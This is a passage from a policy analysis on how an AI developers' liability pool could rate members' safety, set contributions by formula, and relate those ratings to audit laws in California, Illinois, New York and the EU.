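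The three-month limit is a judgement. A shorter limit would be safer, but experts and money are limited, and a pool of five to eight members would already need 20 to 32 rounds of tests a year, before counting new models. Frequent testing also gives developers more chances to learn what the tests contain and train their models to pass them. The raters would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, but replacing tests makes it harder to compare scores from one quarter to the next. They could keep a small secret set unchanged for a year so that at least part of each score remained comparable.

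## How an AI liability pool could set contributions from ratings

Once a pool has graded its members, it needs a rule for turning the grades into payments. Several proposals would make AI developers share the cost of a catastrophe and charge riskier companies more. None combines peer ratings with a formula for contributions, but together they include most of the elements needed to do so.

Ordinary insurers are pulling back from AI risk, which gives developers more reason to consider a pool. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. The most obvious founding members already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration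 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not among them, so a voluntary pool built on the forum could leave out a major developer.

### Liability comes first

A company will pay little for liability insurance if it does not expect to be held liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the working group's draft, argues that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is one way to create that liability. It would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

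In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. But even strict liability stops deterring a company once the damage exceeds everything it owns. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage, and the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million, so the developer would owe up to that much on top of the $10 million.

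Tort liability needs no safety rating, because a court sets damages after an accident. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Weil accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does not solve another problem. Safety research benefits every developer, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Developers could fund that research jointly through a pool.

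### What the proposals say about ratings

The proposal closest to peer rating is a government scheme described in Trout (2024), *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, and in exchange the government would cover disasters too big to insure. Trout points out that the nuclear industry once paid the government similar fees, set in proportion to each plant's maximum power. An operator could not lower that fee by running its plant more carefully.

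To price the risk, the government would survey experts every year, including the developers. It would ask, for example, how likely a particular disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Respondents would also predict one another's answers, and the government would pay more for answers that were more common than predicted. If respondents expected 10 percent of the group to put a risk above 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent did, those 30 percent would earn a reward. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to be honest and have no other reason to lie.

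Developers do have another reason to lie, because their estimates determine their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's estimate when calculating its own fee. Developers could still agree to give one another low estimates, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to raise its competitors' fees. That temptation undermines collusion, but it does not make the estimates accurate. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and have independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

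Even a small minority could distort an average. If 96 experts put a risk at 1 percent and four rivals claimed it was 10 percent, the average would be 1.36 percent, more than a third too high. The median would stay at 1 percent. Trout says the survey method needs more testing.

His later work relies on an insurer instead of a survey. In 2025 Trout, who works for the AI insurance company AIUC, proposed requiring a few leading developers each to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, to meet the requirement. He would encourage them to form a mutual, under threat of a joint underwriting association, in which the government makes ordinary insurers share the risk. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does.

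*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) proposes that members of such a mutual pay premiums based on their risk profiles and levels of activity. It does not say who would judge the risk profiles or how much a good profile should lower a member's premium. Private raters could not run classified tests, such as tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from them.

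Another proposal, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), would require developers to cover damage that another developer caused but could not pay for, even if they had not formed a mutual. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal is based on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges banks according to formulas.

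Computing power and revenue reflect how much a developer does more than how carefully it works. A company could double its security staff without changing either. But Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another and perhaps forming mutuals that scale contributions to risk and offer more cover to members that adopt more safety practices. Large American law firms already insure one another this way, although they compete for clients. This precedent is encouraging for an AI pool, but law firms face malpractice claims much more often than AI developers are likely to face catastrophes, so law firm mutuals have more evidence for setting prices.

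Some proposals use independent ratings. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" of its safety practices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would instead protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection could be worth far more to developers than a discount on contributions, but victims would lose a source of compensation if the certifier had been too lenient.

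### The case from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can price AI safety well enough to improve it. They base this on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Insurers usually assess a company with a long questionnaire, which can show that the company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. They therefore set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often saves nothing.

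Better assessments are possible, but clients dislike intrusive ones and can move to a less demanding insurer. Insurers also lack good evidence about which safeguards work. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provide sometimes discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, in case a plaintiff obtains the report. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers may help AI companies limit their liability without making their systems safer. They would prefer that governments require companies to report risks and incidents.

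Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require controls such as multifactor authentication. He also argues that crude prices can still do some good, because a developer that pays more as it deploys more AI has a reason to limit risky activity even if the insurer cannot tell how careful the developer is.

A compulsory pool with one insurer would avoid part of the problem in cyber insurance, because members could not switch to an insurer with an easier assessment. Its raters could also work inside the companies instead of relying on questionnaires. But they would know even less than cyber insurers about which safeguards prevent the worst losses, because they would have almost no claims to learn from. The critics therefore have a weaker case against a pool's ability to inspect its members than against its ability to set accurate prices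 from those inspections.

### The contribution formula

A simple tariff can combine a measure of activity, like Friedman's, with a safety rating. Each member pays

*c* = *T* × *w* × *r* / Σ(*w* × *r*),

where *T* is the amount the pool needs to collect, *w* is the member's share of the industry's exposure, and *r* is its relativity, which comes from its grade. The Σ means that the pool adds up *w* × *r* for all its members. A relativity of 0.7 is the best grade in this example and 1.2 is the worst.

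Suppose the pool needs $1 billion a year. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover. If those rates held for larger policies, five developers each buying $2 billion of cover at 10 percent would pay $1 billion in total. But Trout expects the private market to fail somewhere above $500 million of cover, well short of $2 billion, so the real price could be higher.

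| Member | Share of exposure | Relativity | Contribution | Contribution if C improves to 0.85 | Contribution under a fixed tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.85 | $283m | $293m | $255m |
| B | 25% | 0.7 | $194m | $201m | $175m |
| C | 20% | 1 | $222m | $195m | $200m |
| D | 15% | 1 | $167m | $172m | $150m |
| E | 10% | 1.2 | $133m | $138m | $120m |
| Total, before rounding | 100% | | $1,000m | $1,000m | $900m |

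If C moves up one grade, it saves $27 million and the other four pay the difference, with A paying almost $10 million of it. If A's staff help to grade C, A has a direct financial reason to mark C down, in addition to any customers it might win. NEIL's retrospective premium has the same feature, since a discount for one utility means a higher multiple for all.

This formula protects the fund when grades are inflated across the board, because cutting everyone's relativity by 15 percent leaves contributions unchanged. But a smaller group can still profit by inflating each other's grades. If C and D both move from 1 to 0.85, they save about $38 million together, which A, B and E must pay instead.

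With a fixed tariff, *c* = *T* × *w* × *r*, each member's payment depends only on its own grade and share, so A gains nothing directly when C gets a harsh grade. But the pool collects $900 million instead of $1 billion, because the average relativity in the example is below 1. If all the relativities fell by 15 percent, it would collect $765 million. All five members would save money, so a fixed tariff gives them more reason to grade one another leniently.

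Members can also regain a motive to rate each other harshly if the pool returns its surplus to them, as mutuals normally do. Under the fixed tariff, C pays $30 million more with a relativity of 1 than with 0.85. If the mutual distributes this extra money according to exposure, A gets 30 percent of it, or $9 million, which is nearly as much as it would have gained under the other formula. To remove the motive, the pool would have to keep the surplus in reserve or spend it elsewhere, such as on the shared safety research that Trout wants to fund from developers' fees.

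Under both versions, if all five developers double their use of AI agents, their shares do not change, so a pool with a fixed target charges them no more. Trout's argument that crude prices restrain risky activity would then fail for the industry as a whole. The target has to rise with total exposure, measured, for example, by the hours agents work or the computing power developers use to train models.

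### What a better grade would be worth

A discount is most likely to change a developer's behaviour if the saving exceeds the cost of earning it. This is hardest to achieve when earning the discount means delaying a new model, because the largest developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The table shows how long a delay C's saving would cover, assuming that a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10 percent and that a delay costs the company only that extra revenue.

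| Annual revenue | Cost of one day's delay | Delay covered by one better grade ($27m) | Delay covered by moving from worst to best ($89m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2.7m | 10 days | 32 days |
| $30 billion | $8.2m | 3 days | 11 days |
| $60 billion | $16.4m | Less than 2 days | 5 days |

The cost of a delay could be higher, since customers who move to a rival may not come back and investors may lose confidence. It could be lower if the company spends less on computing or avoids an embarrassing failure. But the discount is too small for these adjustments to matter much. For one better grade to cover the cost of a 30-day delay at a company with $30 billion in revenue, the pool would have to collect about $9 billion a year, and C would pay about $2 billion of that before the discount.

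The catastrophe bonds would provide an even weaker incentive at first. In the AI Frontiers example, five developers each pay about $10 million a year. Together they would get $350 million to $500 million of cover, at an annual cost of 10 to 14 percent of that amount. A 30 percent discount would save a developer $3 million a year, which would offset about nine hours of delay at the company with $30 billion in revenue.

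Contributions that members owe only after a disaster are not much better. If the pool had to collect $20 billion after a catastrophe, C's better grade would save it $536 million. But if the chance of that were 1 in 100 each year, the expected saving would be only about $5 million a year. Executives who think a catastrophe is less likely than that would value the saving even less.

A discount could still pay for safety measures that cost money but take little time. C's $27 million would cover 54 more engineers at $500,000 each, who could search logs for near misses or build better barriers around test systems. The pool could use prices to encourage this sort of work, but it should make any safety measure that might delay a release a condition of cover. Replying to doubts about pricing, Trout similarly argues that insurers that cannot measure a company's risk precisely can still refuse to insure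 it until it adopts a particular safeguard.

The same $27 million also gives companies a large incentive to influence their ratings. A company that would not postpone a model by a week for that amount might still spend $2 million on consultants and lawyers to argue for a better grade. A bigger discount would justify more spending on both safety work and disputes over grades.

### What each safeguard prevents

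If the pool employs and pays the raters, a developer cannot hire a friendly one or threaten to take its business elsewhere. That was a central part of the audit reform in Gujarat. But members could still press the pool's managers to cut the raters' budget.

Independent re-inspection can catch both generous and hostile grades. A separate team would repeat part of the assessment without knowing the original result. If the team visited two of the five members at random each year, any one member would have about a 22 percent chance of going three years without a visit. The pool could reduce that chance by also re-inspecting any member whose grade had changed. Re-inspection works best for facts that both teams can check, such as whether an agent can get out of a test environment, and less well for judgments about a company's leadership.

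Broad bands reduce disputes over small differences in score. If the pool used a 100-point scale with relativities running evenly from 1.2 to 0.7, each point would change C's annual contribution by about $1 million under the fixed tariff. With four bands, most one-point changes would not affect the contribution, but one that crossed a boundary could change it by $30 million or more. The pool could require both inspection teams to agree before a member crosses a boundary.

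A cap on discounts limits both the reward for inflating a grade and the damage to the fund. The fixed tariff collects $700 million if every member gets a best relativity of 0.7, but at least $850 million if the best is 0.85. The pool must also limit surcharges for bad grades, because a member's potential gain from a lenient rater depends on the full range between the best and worst relativities. For example, a member that improves from 1.2 to 1 saves more than one that improves from 1 to 0.85.

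Surcharges after incidents correct a grade that gave a company too much credit for good procedures, but they can also encourage secrecy. If reporting an incident costs company C $21 million and a concealed incident has a 25 percent chance of coming to light, the penalty for concealment must exceed $84 million to make reporting cheaper on average. Weil warns that punitive damages might lead a company to eliminate the small incidents that trigger a penalty without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and the same applies to surcharges. He would therefore tie the penalty to how closely the small harm and the catastrophic risk are related. He acknowledges that this would still do little about catastrophes that are rarely preceded by smaller failures.

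Directors from outside the industry help protect the people who set the pool's rules from its largest members. Trout observes that no single policyholder controls a mutual's board, but a few large ones could control it together. In the example, A and B would have 55 percent of the votes if votes were allocated by exposure. They could choose a tariff that suited them or dismiss a head rater they found too strict. Outside directors would have less to gain from either, though they might depend on the members' staff to explain the technology.

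Finally, someone must lose money when the ratings are wrong. An outside insurer that paid a tenth of every loss would have a reason to question generous grades. It might also favor overly harsh grades if they brought in more money, so it should be able to demand a re-inspection but not set the grade. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best, to keep it from underpricing risk to please developers. Even so, an insurer could collect premiums for many years before a catastrophe showed that the grades were worthless.

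### A workable combination

A pool could use these safeguards together as follows:

- It sets a fixed tariff every three years, with relativities of 0.85, 1 and 1.2, and increases the total as the industry's activity grows.
- Its own permanent raters set the grades. Specialists on loan from members can advise them but not vote.
- A separate team re-inspects two members a year, and any other member whose grade changes.
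- A serious incident adds 0.1 to a member's relativity if the member reports it promptly and 0.5 if it conceals it.
- Directors from outside the industry hold a majority on the board.
- An outside insurer takes a tenth of every loss and agrees in advance to accept whatever the tariff collects.
- Surplus money goes into the reserve or safety research, not back to the members.
- A few essential safeguards are conditions of cover, whatever a member's grade.

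With these relativities, B's discount shrinks from 30 to 15 percent. To collect $1 billion from the five members, the pool would set *T* in the fixed tariff at about $1.07 billion. If every member later got the top grade, the pool would collect $907 million. The outside insurer would bear the $93 million shortfall, so it would have a reason to find out whether the members had really improved. Moving one grade would change C's contribution by $32 million a year at the top of the scale and $43 million at the bottom.

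The parts of this design depend on one another. The fixed tariff removes the direct reward for grading harshly but encourages leniency, so the pool needs professional raters, re-inspection and an insurer that loses money when grades are inflated. The narrow range of prices makes a false grade less valuable but also gives developers little reason to delay a dangerous model, so the pool needs to make the most important safety measures conditions of cover.

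Enforcing those conditions is the weakest point. Suppose the pool tells A to fix a serious security problem before a release, and A refuses. If the pool cancels A's cover, it loses the member that provides $272 million of its $1 billion. A can carry on without cover if cover is voluntary. If it is compulsory, the pool has in effect shut down a competitor of its other members, who may gain far more by taking A's customers than they lose from the smaller fund. A would almost certainly sue. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the rules against boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily.

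The government might not want the pool to enforce its rules either. Friedman warns that the failure of a leading developer could interrupt important safety work or pass its staff and technology to less careful companies. A could make the same argument for keeping its cover. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, and an AI pool might be just as reluctant. Outside directors could make the decision fairer, but a public authority would still have to hear A's appeal and, if A lost, stop it from operating uninsured.

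## How regulators could give weight to AI safety ratings

By October 2026, California and Illinois had passed laws on outside assessment of AI developers, and several developers had promised to accept it voluntarily. Under these laws and promises, a developer gains very little from a good assessment.

### California

SB 813, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, lets the state designate auditors it considers expert in assessing AI risk, called "independent verification organizations". The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so rivals will help write the standards but won't rate each other. A designated auditor may charge the developer a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

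Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law refers only to the audit having taken place, not to how well the developer did, so a developer that mentions its audit in court may have to explain what the auditor found. The audit would help the developer even less under strict liability, where the developer's care is not at issue.

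The auditors must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding. They do not have to report what they found at any developer, so the agency may not have the information it needs to treat a safer developer differently.

Legislators had considered a much larger reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version of the bill, private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury described certification as "a powerful affirmative defense". Legislators dropped the presumption in the next version.

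A 2026 draft of the law had two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One measured compliance with the law, and the other measured whether a system substantially exceeded its requirements. The second set resembled INPO's standard of excellence and could have supported a graded rating, but the final law omits it.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They cannot audit their own work or take on a client whose financial or business ties to them would impair their judgment. They must report what they could not examine, which would help a pool judge how much to trust an audit. They must also keep their evidence for ten years, during which plaintiffs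 could try to obtain it.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer can apply as soon as the audit ends.

### Illinois

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

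Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. The auditor also assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. But the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. A company could pass by following a weak framework or fail by missing a step in a demanding one.

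The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. The Act does not guarantee that these officials will see the full report.

A clean audit does not reduce the developer's other duties or postpone the next audit. Bad findings could lead the Attorney General to seek a penalty, which Latham & Watkins put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $3.4 million an hour, so the penalty is a weak deterrent. Customers and investors may worry more about the published findings.

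Developers can also satisfy the Act by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. That standard must require independent audits, so developers cannot use this route to avoid them. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal standard also breaks Illinois law.

Another Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026, offered developers far more protection from liability and required far less scrutiny. According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could have met those conditions without an outsider checking whether it followed the protocol.

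### New York and the European Union

New York considered requiring audits in its RAISE Act but dropped the idea, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers will instead have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A developer that used no outside evaluators can still comply by saying so.

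The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an oversight office that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The department could one day review both a pool's prices and a developer's safety reports. That would make it easier to compare the two, but also easier to rely on one rating for both reviews.

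The European Union gives developers a clearer benefit for following a code of practice as a whole, though a good rating from an evaluator is not enough to earn it. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can rely on the code to show that it meets its legal duties. The European Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue.

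### Promises to accept auditors and evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

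These embedded evaluators could resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who see more of a plant's daily practice than an annual visitor does. But resident inspectors work for the government, while the AI companies choose their evaluators.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

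A developer could still break the law by misrepresenting these assessments. The Illinois Act forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer could violate that rule by claiming that an embedded evaluator had found no serious problems when the evaluator had found several.

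| Measure | Must developers accept an outside assessment? | What a good result brings |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | No defence, but a court can consider the audit |
| California's AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nothing beyond meeting the duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, but they must disclose how far they used one | Nothing |
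| EU code of practice | Signatories must, with exceptions | Nothing by itself, but following the code helps show compliance |
| White House accord | Signatories promise to | Nothing in law |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to | Nothing in law |

None of these measures offers a well-rated developer fewer inspections. The American state laws rely mainly on company documents and hired auditors, so there are few routine government inspections to reduce. A state that wanted to copy the NRC's or OSHA's relief would first have to build an inspection programme.

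### Could a pool's rating count as an audit?

A developer in a pool would want one assessment to serve both its insurer and its regulators. California's SB 813 encourages this by directing the agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. But the rules on independence could exclude the pool's own raters.

The Illinois Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it does not define "financial interest." If the pool were a mutual, each member would own part of the organization that employs the raters. The pool would also lose money after a catastrophe at any member, which might count as another financial interest. A similar question under SB 813 is whether an auditor is free from the control of the company it assesses.

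These rules conflict with the argument that insurers such as NEIL and AIUC want accurate grades because they pay for mistakes. Illinois calls for an auditor with no stake in the developer. Such an auditor has less reason to protect the developer, but also loses less if it misses a serious danger.

The pool could pay a fixed fee to a separate rating company that its members do not own. That company could then do the Illinois audit and the pool's rating in one visit. The pool's outside insurer could still question lenient grades without doing the audit itself.

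### When one wrong rating weakens two checks

Suppose a regulator inspects highly rated developers less often, and the pool already charges them less. If ratings are accurate, this focuses financial pressure and inspections on the developers that need them. But a developer whose rating is too generous gets both a lower premium and a lower chance of inspection, when a higher premium and an inspection would be most useful.

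For example, a developer has a serious fault in the barriers around its test systems. The raters overlook such faults 20 percent of the time. If they do, a normal inspection finds the fault 60 percent of the time and a reduced inspection 30 percent. A normal premium prompts the company to find and fix the fault itself 20 percent of the time, and a discounted premium 10 percent. The premium has only a small effect here because the discount is small. If the checks work independently, the chance that the fault survives all of them is:

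| What a good grade brings | Chance that the fault survives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% |
| A lower premium | 7.2% |
| Fewer inspections | 11.2% |
| Both | 12.6% |

Lowering premiums and easing inspections together nearly doubles the chance that the fault survives, mostly because of the lighter inspections. A regulator therefore has more to lose than the pool does by relying on a bad rating.

The checks may not be independent. If inspectors look for the same things as the raters, they will tend to miss the same faults. Suppose a normal inspection finds only 20 percent of the faults that raters miss, and a reduced inspection finds 10 percent. The chance that a fault survives is then 12.8 percent without any relief and 16.2 percent with both kinds. Relief raises the chance less here because even normal inspections find few of the faults that raters miss.

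Giving certified developers a defence to liability would also make premiums and claims less reliable as measures of safety. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and victims would win in court 80 percent of the time. Its insurer expects to pay $16 million a year. If certification lowers the victims' chance of winning to 40 percent, the insurer expects to pay $8 million and can halve the premium, although an accident is just as likely as before. A researcher who tested the ratings against successful claims could then wrongly conclude that certified developers were safer, so the pool should validate its grades against accidents as well.

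### The case for relief

The best argument for relief is that inspectors are scarce. Suppose a highly rated developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault and a badly rated one has a 30 percent chance, and the regulator moves half of the first developer's inspection time to the second. The chance of finding an existing fault falls from 60 to 30 percent at the highly rated developer and rises from 60 to 75 percent at the badly rated one. In every 100 such cases, the regulator can expect to miss 1.5 more faults at the highly rated developers and find 4.5 more at the badly rated ones.

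However, the gain depends on the rating staying accurate once relief gives companies a reason to inflate it. If the highly rated developer's grade were inflated and its actual chance of a serious fault were 15 percent, the regulator would miss 4.5 more faults at that developer, and the gain would disappear.

Regulatory relief can also persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. If a rating could only bring more inspections, a developer would have little reason to seek a rating. But a pool already offers its members insurance and a discount for good grades, so the regulator may not need to offer relief as well. And if the law requires an assessment, as in Illinois, developers cannot avoid a bad result by declining to be assessed.

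Relief rewards candour, as supporters argue, only if the regulator gives it for reporting problems. If relief depends on a high grade, a company may lose it when an employee tells the raters about a fault, which gives managers another reason to keep employees quiet. A regulator that wants candour should reduce the penalty for a fault that a company reports promptly, whatever the company's grade. The NRC staff's proposal to disregard some faults that operators themselves find follows this logic.

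### Letting a rating only add scrutiny

Under the alternative rule, regulators give every developer the same basic inspections and add more only after a bad grade. American nuclear regulation works roughly this way. INPO can alert the NRC to a troubled plant, as it did at Peach Bottom, but a grade of 1, INPO's best, does not reduce the NRC's baseline inspections.

This rule limits the harm from a false grade. A dangerous developer that persuades raters not to give it a bad grade still gets a normal inspection, which in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of finding the fault the raters missed. Under the relief rule, a false high grade would cut that chance to 30 percent. The motive to inflate grades remains, because a developer facing extra inspections that would cost it $20 million in delays gains as much by avoiding them as it would from relief worth $20 million.

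Raters may also hesitate to give a bad grade if they know it will bring in the government. Competitors might instead mark a rival down to burden it with inspectors. But those inspectors could find that the grade was wrong, whereas nobody may look closely at a company with a grade that is too generous.

The main cost of this rule is that the regulator must pay for normal inspections of good developers as well as extra inspections of bad ones. A regulator overseeing only five to eight frontier developers could afford this much more easily than OSHA, which oversees millions of workplaces. But with so few developers, each mistake is also more serious, because one company's models may reach hundreds of millions of people.

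A regulator could still offer limited relief from paperwork, such as accepting one audit report in place of several similar ones, while keeping its own inspections. Several regulators would then depend on the same auditor, so at least one of them should repeat part of the audit each year without knowing the original result.

If a regulator reduces inspections for developers with good grades, the relief should end automatically when the grade expires or the developer has a serious incident. This would avoid OSHA's slowness in removing sites, because the developer would have to show that it still deserved the relief. The regulator should also fully inspect some randomly chosen, highly rated developers every year. It would then learn how often the ratings miss serious faults, which it could not learn by inspecting only developers with bad grades.
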